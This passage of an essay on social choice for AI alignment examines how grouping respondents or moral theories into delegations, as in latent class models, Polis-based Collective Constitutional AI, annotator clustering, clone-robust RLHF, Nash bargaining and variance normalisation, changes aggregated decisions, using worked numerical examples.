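| Second row divided by first | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.29 | 1.35 |

If the four ratios in the last row were equal, the two systems would choose the same policy from every pair. The ratios are nearly equal, so the systems choose differently only when two policies are almost tied. The three-class average puts slightly more emphasis on safety and slightly less on time. In each of the three disagreements that Martinho and colleagues describe in detail, the one-class system chose a quicker policy and the three-class system chose a safer one.

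Martinho and colleagues introduced classes to avoid averaging everybody into a single profile, but this formula and this rule average the classes together at the last step. Other rules would keep the classes separate. If the largest class, the Want-it-all's, decided everything, the result would reverse for 10 of the 120 possible pairs of original policies. Delegates who bargained could use the difference between the Efficient, who care about time, and the Financially-driven, who care about tax.

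The published scores also seem to contain an error. Martinho and colleagues add the constant for opposing policies to each policy's score, although Chorus and colleagues attach the same constant to the status quo. This makes no difference when a system compares two policies, because both scores change by the same amount. But the policy that cuts tax and travel time but increases injuries and deaths scores 0.48 in the three-class system, so a system that approved every policy with a positive score would adopt it, even though 71% of respondents opposed it.

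### Consistent classes get more than their share

Adding up class scores raises another problem, because the size of a score depends partly on how consistently people answer. The model has no natural unit of utility, so it assumes the same fixed amount of randomness in everyone's answers and measures preferences against that. If one class answers more predictably than another, the model can only account for this by giving that class larger weights.

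Suppose two classes of 500 people disagree about a policy. Members of one support it 95% of the time, and members of the other oppose it 80% of the time. Each class's score is the logarithm of its odds, which gives ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the policy and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 against it. The policy wins easily even though the classes are the same size, and the opponents would need to make up 68% of the population to stop it.

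People who feel strongly may well answer more consistently, in which case the extra influence partly reflects how much is at stake for them. But consistent answers may also come from people who are more attentive, more used to questionnaires or more alike. If the opponents' class combined 400 people who always oppose the policy with 100 who always support it, it would have the same 80% figure and low score. Mixing people with different views makes a class look undecided, which probably explains why all four weights in the one-class commuter model are smaller than the three-class averages.

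In the commuter data, the effect is moderate. One measure of a class's influence is its population share multiplied by the gap between its highest and lowest scores for the 16 policies. On this measure, the Want-it-all's have 70% of the influence, compared with 65% of the population. The Financially-driven have 11% of the influence and the Efficient 19%. Normalising the classes' scores would make their influence match their population shares, but would also hide any real difference in how much they care.

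### How the questionnaire shapes the groups

Both methods group people by whatever divides them most across all the questions, so a subject with many questions is more likely to divide the groups. Suppose 400 people answer ten yes-or-no questions, eight about animals and two about privacy. Half favour animal protection and answer yes to all eight animal questions, and the other half answer no to all eight. Within each half, 100 people favour strict privacy rules and answer yes to both privacy questions, and the other 100 answer no to both. This gives four kinds of respondent, with 100 people in each.

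The surveyor runs k-means with two groups. The method searches for the division with the smallest total squared distance between people and their group's centre. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, a question that splits a group evenly adds 0.25 to each member's squared distance from the centre.

| Questionnaire | Total squared distance if groups divide over animals | If groups divide over privacy | Groups that k-means chooses |
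|---|---|---|---|
| 8 questions on animals, 2 on privacy | 200 | 800 | For and against animal protection |
| 2 questions on animals, 8 on privacy | 800 | 200 | For and against strict privacy rules |

Respondents hold the same opinions in both rows, but each delegation is evenly split over privacy in the first parliament and over animals in the second. A latent class model has the same weakness. It assumes that answers within a class are independent, so it counts eight versions of one question as eight separate pieces of evidence about a respondent's class.

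The surveyor can reduce this problem by deciding which subjects matter before writing any questions, then giving each subject equal weight in the clustering, however many questions it has. Somebody must still decide what counts as one subject, which is a milder form of the theory-individuation problem.

The groups also depend on the size of the changes in a question. Chorus and colleagues ran a pilot study with 30 people and chose amounts that would make the four consequences about equally important to respondents. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means tax divided the commuters partly because the researchers had set the tax change at €300. If the change had been €30, the Financially-driven would have had much less reason to answer differently from everyone else.

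The formula for the scores also limits which views the model can find. In Martinho and colleagues' formula, a large enough tax cut can outweigh any number of deaths, so no class can represent the view that trading lives for money is simply wrong. Chorus and colleagues tested a different formula, with a fixed penalty for any policy that cuts tax or travel time while increasing injuries or deaths. They estimated the penalty at −0.44, almost as large as the effect of a longer commute, though it narrowly missed significance on the usual two-sided test. The later study *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors* fitted latent classes with such penalties and found that some groups treat these trades as taboo and others don't. A model without the penalty would have to represent people who object on principle as placing a very high value on safety.

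### Opinion groups in Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked Americans to help write a chatbot's constitution, a list of principles used in its training (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The 1,002 participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and irrelevant or offensive statements, which left 275.

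Polis uses principal components analysis to reduce each participant's votes to two coordinates that keep as much of the variation between people as possible, then groups the participants with k-means. Huang and colleagues followed this standard procedure and got two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members. That is a total of 1,094, more than the reported number of participants. In a 100-seat parliament, the groups would have about 65 and 35 seats.

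The project used the groups to score statements rather than to appoint delegates. Each statement's score, called "group-aware consensus", is the estimated proportion who agree in one group multiplied by the proportion who agree in the other. If 90% of the larger group and half of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, even though about 76% of people agree overall. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match Anthropic's existing constitution. The lowest selected score was 0.723, so each selected statement had the support of at least 72% of each group. Anthropic (2023) put the final total at 75 principles and reported a high degree of consensus on most statements.

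Either group could block a statement, whatever the group's size, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) oversimplifies when it describes this process as a kind of majority rule. But this protects only the minorities that the clustering finds. If a religious minority of 5% were spread evenly over both groups and all its members opposed a statement, the statement could still score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90.

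The score also depends on the number of groups. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller group agree with one statement, while 84% and 90% agree with another. The first statement scores 0.760 and the second 0.756. If Polis had divided the smaller group into two halves with the same opinions, the smaller group's agreement would count twice. With the same votes, the first statement would then score 0.61 and the second 0.68, so the second would rank higher.

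Participants wrote most of the questionnaire, which limited the organisers' power to choose what would divide people. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, but Huang and colleagues think these made little difference among 275 statements. The organisers also merged similar statements when drafting the final list, so that repetition would not give an idea extra weight. But Polis had already formed the groups by then, so if participants had proposed many versions of one idea, those versions could still have influenced who was grouped with whom.

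Participants cast about 34 votes each. If Polis had shown them statements at random, two people would have voted on roughly four of the same statements, which is little evidence for deciding whether they belong in the same group.

### How recent projects chose the number of groups

Researchers now often cluster annotators, the people who label or compare texts to train AI systems, so that a system can learn several perspectives instead of an average. They choose the number of clusters in very different ways.

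*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) used the BIC more conventionally than Martinho and colleagues did. It reports a survey of which ethical principles people in several countries want AI systems to follow, such as privacy or avoiding harm. The researchers fitted latent class models and chose four classes because the BIC was lower for four than for three or five, so they had no need to stop before the BIC began to rise.

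*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) used k-means with every number of groups from 2 to 20 and compared the results using the silhouette score. Each person's score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is their average distance to the other members of their own group and *b* is their average distance to members of the nearest other group. The average score over everyone is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart.

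Among the English-language annotators, three groups scored best, at 0.43, which indicates a good deal of overlap between groups. The groups had 75, 224 and 49 members and labelled texts as sexist 22%, 44% and 64% of the time, respectively. Among the Spanish-language annotators, two groups scored best, at 0.465, but the researchers chose three. One of the two groups contained people who labelled anywhere from 7% to 89% of texts as sexist. Using three groups reduced the average gap between an annotator's rate and their group's rate from 10 percentage points to 6. A fourth group would have been almost indistinguishable from one of the others, with rates only 2.4 points apart.

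The researchers identified people whom the two-group solution would misrepresent and showed that a third group helped, which is a better reason to overrule a criterion than a general appeal to interpretability. A surveyor building a parliament could similarly add a group when the existing delegates would vote against many of the people they represent on actual decisions. Another limitation of the silhouette score is that it needs at least two groups to compare, so it can't show that respondents are best treated as one group.

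*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree with each other, and sets the number of groups equal to the smallest number of labels that any text received. A minimum of three labels per text gives three groups, and if the project had paid for five labels per text, there would be five. This may be practical for training a classifier, but it would be a poor rule for a parliament, because the number of views would depend on the budget rather than on what respondents think.

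Some projects don't sort people into groups first. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that very fine clusters may contain too little data and that coarse ones can hide disagreement within them. It instead proposes a small set of reward models, which score an AI system's possible answers. Each model is meant to reflect a coherent subset of preferences.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) estimates each person's preferences separately and describes them with 15 numbers. One of its datasets has more than 200,000 comparisons between answers, from over 3,000 annotators in five countries. The researchers kept only the 2,387 people who had made at least 20 comparisons, which excluded at least a fifth of the annotators. Even 20 comparisons are not many for estimating 15 numbers. A latent class model can include people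 who answered only a few questions, because it fills in their likely preferences from others who answered similarly. A parliament with one delegate per person would have to leave such people out or use grouping to predict what they want.

For a parliament, the surveyor should fix the rule for choosing the number of groups before seeing which decisions each number would produce. Otherwise, the surveyor could easily find a reason to choose the number that gives the preferred result. Departing from the rule can be sensible, as the Spanish case shows, but the surveyor should then also publish the shares and preferences for the rejected number. Others can then check whether the choice affected any decisions. Nobody can yet do this for the commuters' fourth class without refitting the model.

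## What splitting a view does when its branches agree

Splitting respondents into four classes instead of three, or a religion into denominations, sometimes only separates people who want the same thing done. Under My Favourite Theory, such a split reversed Sophie's decision. Newberry and Ord think a moral parliament avoids this problem because its delegates vote as individuals. On their account, it makes no difference whether utilitarianism has 90 delegates or ten varieties of it have nine each, as long as all ten varieties want the same thing in that case.

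One invented population is enough to test this claim. A city's AI system has to decide how to use an empty building. A religion with 45% of the residents wants a hospice, a secular view with 35% wants a research laboratory, and a third view with 20% wants an animal sanctuary. The religion has three denominations, with 20%, 15% and 10% of the residents, and they agree completely about the building. The surveyor can list the religion as one view or as three.

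### When one view or a majority decides

If the largest view decides, the building becomes a hospice when the surveyor treats the religion as one view. When the surveyor splits the religion, the secular view is the largest, with 35% against 20% for the biggest denomination, and the building becomes a laboratory. If the parliament instead counts the votes for each option, the hospice gets 45% either way, because the denominations' shares of 20%, 15% and 10% add up to 45%.

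Proportional chances voting, which Newberry and Ord prefer, also passes the test. The delegates expect a lottery, so the ten from the smallest denomination can offer another delegation ten percentage points of probability whether they negotiate alone or in a bloc of 45.

Bargaining works differently if the delegates know that an option needs more than half the votes. With three delegations, any two have a majority and none has one alone, so the third view, with 20 seats, is as powerful as the religion, with 45. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, gives them equal scores. If delegations join a coalition one at a time, a delegation's score is the fraction of all possible orders in which it takes the coalition past half.

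| | Share of seats | Voting power with three delegations | Voting power with five delegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion (all denominations) | 45% | 33% | 35% |
| Secular view | 35% | 33% | 45% |
| Third view | 20% | 33% | 20% |

Splitting the religion hardly changes its own power, but it moves 12 or 13 points from the third view to the secular one. The index treats the denominations as independent. If they negotiated as a bloc, which would be natural when they agree, the figures in the middle column would apply again. Under majority rule, whoever runs the parliament therefore has to decide whether like-minded delegates bargain together, and that decision can affect people outside the religion.

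### Equal seats and square-root votes

A surveyor who wanted to protect small views might give every view the same number of seats. The religion would then have one-third of the seats if counted as a single view, but a three-fifths majority if counted as three denominations, even though its membership is the same in both cases.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* gives a less obvious case. Suppose each theory gets a voting budget equal to its credence, and casting *n* votes uses *n*² of that budget. A theory with 40% credence can cast √0.4, or about 0.63, votes. In the paper's example, an AI system has 40% credence in deontology and 60% in utilitarianism, and has to decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. Utilitarianism gets about 0.77 votes and wins with 55% of the total.

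The designer then learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of deontology and gives each of them 20%. Both forms still oppose diverting the trolley. Each buys √0.2, or about 0.45, votes. Together they have about 0.89 votes, which is 54% of the total, so they win. The first part of a budget buys more votes than later parts of the same size, so splitting a budget between two views buys more votes than giving it all to one. For the same reason, the hospice would have 39% of the votes if the religion were one view and 53% if it were three.

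The paper avoids this by making a theory's votes, instead of its budget, proportional to its credence. A surveyor could also keep the square-root rule and give each respondent an equal budget, so that delegates actually vote as individuals. If all the residents then spent their whole budgets on the building, each would buy the same number of votes, and the hospice would be back at 45%.

### Entry thresholds

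Many national parliaments admit only parties with some minimum share of the vote, and a surveyor might do the same to keep the delegate list short. With a minimum of 12%, the undivided religion keeps its 45%. If the surveyor splits it, the smallest denomination, with 10%, is excluded. The other two have 35% between them, the same as the secular view. After the remaining shares are rescaled to total 100%, the two denominations together have 38.9%, the secular view also has 38.9%, and the third view has 22.2%.

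A minimum of 16% would exclude two denominations and leave the secular view ahead, with 46.7% against 26.7% for the hospice. At 21%, only the secular view would qualify.

The respondents who lose their representation should each count as much as anyone else if the weights are read as representation. If the list has to be short, the surveyor can first merge views that agree on every decision the parliament faces, then apply the minimum. A small view that can't be merged with another could still fall below the minimum. The surveyor could ask the respondents who hold it which of the remaining views they would accept as a substitute.

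### Rounding to whole seats

A parliament with only a few seats has to round the shares. The D'Hondt method, which many countries use, divides each party's share of the vote by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the seats to the largest results. With ten seats, it works out as follows:

| View | Share divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | Seats if the religion is one view | Seats if it is three |
|---|---|---|---|
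| Religion as one view | 45, 22.5, 15, 11.25, 9 | 5 | – |
| First denomination | 20, 10, 6.67, 5, 4 | – | 2 |
| Second denomination | 15, 7.5, 5, 3.75, 3 | – | 1 |
| Third denomination | 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5, 2 | – | 1 |
| Secular view | 35, 17.5, 11.67, 8.75, 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Third view | 20, 10, 6.67, 5, 4 | 2 | 2 |

The religion gets five seats as one view and four as three, which leaves it tied with the secular view. The method is equivalent to dividing each view's share of the population by the same number and ignoring any remainder. When the religion is undivided, this divisor is 9%, and the religion's 45% gives it exactly five seats. With the same divisor, the denominations would have 2, 6 and 1 percentage points left over. These remainders add up to enough for a fifth seat, but the denominations can't combine them. The divisor has to fall to 8.75% to fill the last seat, which goes to the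 secular view.

Newberry and Ord avoid rounding by making the parliament larger. In the simplest case they assign one delegate to each percentage point of credence, and they note that a fraction of a percentage point would need a fraction of a delegate. If every credence is a ratio of whole numbers, some larger parliament gives each theory a whole number of delegates. Here 20 seats would be enough, since the religion would have nine seats as one view, or four, three and two seats as three views. A survey of 1,000 people never needs more than 1,000 seats. If the delegates are simulated, the surveyor can instead give each view one delegate whose vote has exactly the right weight.

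### Adding up scores

Suppose the surveyor also asks how good each use of the building would be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose scores are comparable across views.

| | Religion (45%) | Secular view (35%) | Third view (20%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice | 10 | 0 | 2 | 4.9 |
| Laboratory | 0 | 10 | 3 | 4.1 |
| Sanctuary | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5.9 |

The sanctuary wins because it is everyone's first or second choice. The religion adds 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 to the sanctuary's total. If the surveyor lists the denominations separately, they add 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which also sum to 1.8. Normalising the scores first makes no difference, because denominations with the same scores are rescaled in the same way.

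The weights have to be population shares, though. If each view counted equally, the sanctuary would still beat the hospice by 6.7 to 4.0 with the religion undivided, but splitting the religion into three would make the hospice win by 6.4 to 5.6.

Small disagreements between branches also change summed scores only slightly. If the smallest denomination gave the sanctuary 5 instead of 4, the sanctuary's total would rise by only 0.1. Merging views with identical scores before looking for the largest would fix the largest-view rule only when the denominations agree exactly. If their scores differed by even a tenth of a point, they would count as separate views again and the laboratory would win.

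### Dividing money instead of choosing one option

In some decisions, everyone can get part of what they want. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) consider Jane, who is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to her credences. In their proposal, each theory has a representative who owns a share of the money and can make contracts with the others.

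If the city has £100 million to spend on hospice care, research and animal sanctuaries, proportional division gives them £45 million, £35 million and £20 million respectively. If the denominations own their shares separately, they have £20 million, £15 million and £10 million, and they spend it all on hospice care, which still gets £45 million. Contracts matter if the only worthwhile hospice costs £40 million. No denomination could afford it alone, but all three want it, so they would agree to pool their money.

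For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals its credence. If three branches of a religion have credences of 20%, 15% and 10% and favor the same option, that option has a 45% chance of winning, just as it would if the religion were not split. The researchers disagree about whether to hold the lottery or choose the option most likely to win it, but splitting the religion makes no difference in either case.

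### The Nash product

Bargaining theory offers a formula for the agreement that negotiators should reach. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply it to moral theories. They choose the option *a* that maximises

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

where uᵢ(a) is the value of the option on theory *i*, dᵢ is the value on that theory of what happens if the talks fail, and pᵢ is the credence in the theory. Each bracket is what a theory gains from the agreement. If any theory gains nothing, the whole product is zero, so the formula favours options that give every theory something.

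Suppose each view values the city's money in proportion to the amount spent on its cause, and nobody gets any money if the talks fail. If *x*, *y* and *z* are the amounts for hospice care, research and sanctuaries, the city maximises x^0.45 × y^0.35 × z^0.20. The best division of a fixed sum is in proportion to the exponents, which again gives £45 million, £35 million and £20 million. If the denominations bargain separately, the first factor becomes x^0.20 × x^0.15 × x^0.10, which is still x^0.45 because the exponents add. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence and note that My Favourite Theory lacks it. They tentatively prefer maximising expected choiceworthiness overall, but not because of splitting.

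The weighted formula does not always match proportional division. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, imagines a banker with 60% credence in a theory that favours spending on global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If the first theory's score rises only with the square root of the money spent on health, and each theory's fallback is its worst outcome, the formula gives health about 43% of the money, compared with 60% under proportional division. Splitting either theory into branches that agree does not change either result.

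The original version of Nash's formula has no exponents, or equivalently the same exponent for everyone. Under this version, the city would maximise x × y × z and give each cause £33.3 million. If the religion is split into three, the product becomes x × x × x × y × z, and hospice care gets £60 million while the other two causes get £20 million each. The group-aware consensus score on Polis is also a product without exponents, so it has the same weakness.

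Kaczmarek and colleagues use the version with equal exponents and say the difference doesn't matter for their purposes. It can matter for a survey, even though they start from proportional shares. Suppose the city's groups could save £30 million by running their programmes jointly, but must agree on how to spend the saving. If they don't agree, each group spends its own share separately.

| | Hospice care | Research | Sanctuaries |
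|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | £45m | £35m | £20m |
| Equal exponents, religion as one view | £55m | £45m | £30m |
| Equal exponents, religion as three views | £63m | £41m | £26m |
| Weights as exponents, either way | £58.5m | £45.5m | £26m |

The surveyor also has to check whether splitting a view changes the fallback, which is what happens if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several fallbacks, such as doing nothing, giving every theory its worst outcome, or holding a lottery in which each theory's chance of getting its way equals its credence. None of them changes when a view splits. But a fallback that gives the largest view control of the whole budget can change. The undivided religion could hold out for all £100 million, and after a split the secular view could do so instead, even with the correct exponents.

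### Harsanyi's joint-bargaining paradox

The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that bargaining theory can predict a worse deal for people who join forces, even though people usually do so hoping for a better one. Suppose three people are dividing £60 using the Nash product with equal exponents, and will get nothing if they disagree. Each gets £20. If two of them bargain as one party, each party gets £30, so the partners get £15 each. This is called the joint-bargaining paradox, and it explains why the religion does so much better as three denominations than as one view when the exponents are equal.

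One explanation is that the partners had two rights to speak in the negotiation and now share one. Vidal-Puga's *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions* presents a bargaining model in which every player has the same chance of making a proposal, including players who have joined a coalition. In an example from earlier work, forming a coalition had been a disadvantage, but under this model it no longer was.

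Rights to speak matter if the negotiation is simulated instead of calculated. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes two approaches to bargaining theory. The first starts from conditions that a fair agreement should satisfy, and the second specifies the steps of a negotiation and works out how players would behave. A parliament whose delegates are language models is closer to the second, so it needs a speaking order. If each view has one turn per round, the religion gets one turn in three as a single view and three in five as separate denominations. The extra turns could be valuable, because later speakers may only be able to accept or reject earlier proposals. If each view's chance of making the next proposal equals its weight, the religion would make 45% of the proposals on average, whether it is listed as one view or three.

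### The general condition

Splitting a view into branches that agree is harmless if the branches' weights add up to the original view's weight and no later rule depends on the number of views or the size of any single view. Later rules include the fallback, the order of speaking and the final vote.

The condition can be put more exactly. For any set of preferences *r*, let W(r) be the total weight of all the views on the list that have those preferences:

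W(r) = Σ wᵢ, summed over every view *i* whose preferences are *r*

A procedure is unaffected by splitting and merging views that agree exactly when its result can be calculated from these totals alone. Splitting a view into agreeing branches leaves every W(r) unchanged, so it can't change anything calculated from them. Conversely, if splitting and merging never matter, one can merge all the views that agree without changing the result, and the merged list contains nothing but the totals. (This assumes that the names of the views make no difference.)

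| Rule | Religion as one view | Religion as three views | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest view decides | Hospice | Laboratory | Size of single views |
| Equal seats for each view | 33% of seats | 60% of seats | Number of views |
| 12% entry threshold | 45% of weight | 38.9% of weight | Size of single views |
| Ten seats by the D'Hondt method | 5 seats | 4 seats | Separate rounding for each view |
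| Square-root votes | 39% of votes | 53% of votes | Separate square root for each view |
| Nash product, equal exponents | £33.3m | £60m | Number of views |
| Votes counted by option | 45% of votes | 45% of votes | No change |
| Summed scores | Sanctuary | Sanctuary | No change |
| Nash product, weights as exponents | £45m | £45m | No change |
| Proportional division | £45m | £45m | No change |

Newberry and Ord's claim is therefore right about the parliament they describe, in which every delegate has one vote, the seats match the credences exactly, and the varieties of utilitarianism agree. But many features that real parliaments have for good reasons, such as entry thresholds and speaking time for each party, would make the result depend on the delegate list. Splitting the religion hurts it under thresholds and D'Hondt rounding and helps it under equal seats and equal exponents, so a surveyor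 can't correct for splitting by always preferring the longer list or the shorter one.

### Cloned delegates and cloned options

In voting theory, "clone" usually refers to options. Options are clones if every voter ranks them together, with no other option in between. The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced a criterion called independence of clones in 1987. A voting rule meets it if adding or removing a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins, or which other option wins if none of them does.

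Counting votes by option gave the same result when the surveyor split the religion's delegates, but the result can change when someone splits their favourite option into near-identical versions. Suppose the city considers two hospices, one with 40 beds and one with 41. If 25% of the population vote for one and 20% for the other, the laboratory wins with 35%, although the hospice would have won if there had been only one version. Delegates who can negotiate would probably settle on one hospice before voting.

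Other rules err in the opposite direction. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. If voters rank the uses of the building by the scores given earlier, the sanctuary wins with 120 points per 100 voters, against 90 each for the hospice and the laboratory. If the city adds the second hospice and everyone slightly prefers the one with 41 beds, that hospice wins with 190 points to the sanctuary's 175. This happens because hospice supporters rank both versions above the sanctuary, and everyone else gives the larger version a point for ranking above the smaller one.

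Instant run-off voting satisfies Tideman's criterion. It repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers each of its votes to that voter's next choice. With one hospice, the sanctuary is eliminated first and its votes go to the laboratory, which wins by 55% to 45%. With two hospices, when one of them is eliminated, its votes go to the other, and the laboratory wins by the same margin.

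### Near-duplicate answers in learning from human feedback

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) extend independence of clones to language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm uses their choices to learn a reward function, which scores every answer. Language models write many of these answers, so a dataset may contain many versions of one answer and few of another.

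Exact copies are rare, so Procaccia and colleagues define a property for near-copies. An algorithm is robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes all the scores by as little as one likes, and if the two answers get similar scores. Procaccia and colleagues measure closeness by the distance between numerical descriptions of the answers, and they assume that no person's opinion changes sharply between close answers.

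They prove that the standard algorithm lacks this property. It ranks answers in the same order as their average win rate against all the answers in the dataset, which is closely related to the Borda count. If someone adds many near-copies of one answer, every other answer's average depends more on how often it beats that answer.

Their alternative gives each answer a weight equal to the fraction of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. In one example, the possible answers are points in a square, and the dataset contains three of the corners, one of which has a weight of 0.375. When they add a new point close to that corner, the corner's weight drops to 0.025 and the new point gets 0.395. Together they have 0.42, only slightly more than the corner had alone, and the other two weights fall slightly. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the algorithm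 with these weights is robust to approximate clones.

They also tried both algorithms on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of people, who attached different amounts of importance to food, art and romance. The standard algorithm gave romance the highest average score on the original dataset, but gave art the highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted algorithm's scores hardly changed. This was a single constructed case, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often clones cause problems in practice.

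None of this settles how to group people, because the proofs concern duplicate answers. In the proofs, the people making the comparisons come at random from a fixed population, and the algorithm has no information about who they are. Procaccia and colleagues also prove that with two people and two answers, no algorithm can reliably recover the average of their scores, however many comparisons it gets. If one person strongly prefers the first answer and the other strongly prefers the second, each answer wins about half the time, even if one preference is much stronger than the other.

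A duplicate person should also affect the result differently from a duplicate answer. Adding a second hospice with one more bed barely expands the city's options, so it should not change the result. A second resident who wants a hospice is another person with a claim to be counted, and should add one person's weight. If a surveyor applied the weighting method to respondents instead of answers, 45 people who gave identical answers would together get the same weight as one person.

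## What merging views does when they disagree

The denominations that wanted a hospice agreed about the building, so merging them lost no information about what their members wanted. Many real denominations disagree, as evangelical and mainline Protestants do about abortion. A merged delegation still needs a single set of preferences, and how the surveyor constructs it can change the decision even if the weights are added correctly.

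Suppose a town's AI system has to settle whether shops may open on a religious day of rest. Denomination A, with 35% of the residents, wants to ban it. Denomination B, with 25%, and secular residents, with 40%, want to allow it. With three separate delegations, permission wins 65% to 35%. If the surveyor merges the denominations into one religious bloc with 60% of the seats, and the whole bloc votes for what most of its members want, the ban wins 60% to 40%. Merging the consequentialists who disagreed about killing one person to save ten causes the same problem.

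### Majorities inside majorities

A ban needs support from only a majority of a bloc that itself has a majority. If a bloc has 51% of the seats and 51% of its members favour a ban, the ban passes with the support of about 26% of the population. If the surveyor had already built each denomination's position from the majority positions of smaller groups, the figure could fall to 51% of 51% of 51%, or about 13%.

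The result also depends on which views the surveyor merges. Merging denomination B with the secular residents changes nothing, because they agree. Merging denomination A with the secular residents creates a bloc with 75% of the seats that favors permission by 40 to 35, so permission wins unanimously. Only merging the two denominations produces a ban. Someone who wanted the shops shut would therefore have a motive to insist on grouping by religion, though religion may look like the natural category for other reasons.

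Newberry and Ord let delegates vote as individuals, but this solves the problem only if each delegate keeps the preferences of their own denomination. The surveyor would then have to record two sets of preferences, so the views would remain separate for voting purposes, even if the religion had one name and one spokesperson.

### Averaging the denominations' scores

Instead of following the majority, the surveyor could average the members' preferences. Let each view give its preferred policy a score of 1 and the other policy 0, and assume that these scores are comparable. Denomination A makes up 35/60 of the religion, so the average scores are

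- ban: (35 × 1 + 25 × 0) / 60 = 0.583
- permission: (35 × 0 + 25 × 1) / 60 = 0.417

The religion's delegation now prefers the ban only mildly because its members are divided. Under summed scores, the ban gets 0.60 × 0.583 = 0.35 and permission gets 0.60 × 0.417 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.65. These totals are the same as with three delegations, because multiplying the religion's average score by its weight gives the sum of its members' weighted scores.

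That changes if the surveyor then normalises every view's scores to run from 0 to 1. The secular scores already do, but the religion's differ by only 0.167. Normalising multiplies that difference by six, so the religion's scores become 1 for the ban and 0 for permission. The ban wins by 0.6 to 0.4, as it did when the bloc followed its majority.

| Treatment of the denominations | Total for the ban | Total for permission |
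|---|---|---|
| Separate delegations | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Merged, following the majority | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Merged, with averaged scores | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Merged, with averaged scores that the surveyor then normalises | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Normalising the average can also let one person decide the outcome. Suppose the survey has 1,000 respondents, with 300 in each denomination and 400 who are secular. The religion's average scores for the two options are equal, so it has no effect and the secular respondents win. If one person moves from denomination B to denomination A, the averages become 0.502 and 0.498. Normalising turns them into 1 and 0, and the ban wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Without normalisation, the same move would change the totals by only 0.001.

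The surveyor can avoid this by normalising each respondent's or denomination's scores before averaging and leaving the average alone.

### Equal say and variance normalisation

Stretching every view to the same range is a crude way to normalise. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defend variance normalisation. They want theories with equal credence to have equal influence, which they call the "principle of equal say".

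They show that range normalisation can violate this principle. In their example, a person has 1% credence in an absolute prohibition on lying and 99% in a bounded utilitarianism, whose outcomes range from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save the person's family. Equalising the ranges makes the lie as wrong on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. Under range normalisation, the person should tell the truth, even if their credence in the prohibition is far below 1%. This happens because almost every option falls at one end of the absolutist theory's range, while only extraordinary outcomes fall at the ends of the utilitarian range.

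Variance measures how spread out all of a view's scores are, instead of only the distance between the highest and lowest. For *n* options that count equally, it is

variance = Σ (score − mean)² / n

The square root of the variance is the standard deviation. To equalise the variances, the surveyor divides each view's scores by their standard deviation.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues defend this with a geometrical argument. With two options, a view's scores are the coordinates of a point on a graph. A view that gives both options the same score lies on the diagonal and has no influence on the choice. A view has more influence the further its point is from the diagonal, and that distance is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. They think ordinary straight-line distance is the most natural measure, though other measures would support range normalisation or a third method.

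On this graph, denomination A is at (1, 0) and denomination B is at (0, 1), each about 0.71 from the diagonal. Their average, (0.583, 0.417), is only 0.12 from the diagonal because the two denominations nearly cancel each other out. Variance normalisation moves the average back to the same distance as the secular view, as if the two denominations agreed.

For this decision alone, variance normalisation has the same fault as range normalisation. The secular scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the averaged religious scores 0.083, so equalising them makes the religious preference six times as strong, as before, and the ban wins.

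Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a method "narrow" if it rescales scores separately for each decision, and they prefer a "broad" version. The broad version scales each theory once, using its expected variance over all the decisions that might arise, so a theory can treat some decisions as more important than others. They also prove that narrow methods can recommend option A over B, B over C, and C over A.

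The broad version usually gets the shops right. Suppose the AI system will face many equally likely yes-or-no decisions, and every view scores its preferred answer 1 and the other 0. The denominations agree about a fraction *q* of the decisions. On the rest, the average religious scores differ by only one-sixth. Compared with the secular view, the merged religion's variance is

q + (1 − q) / 36

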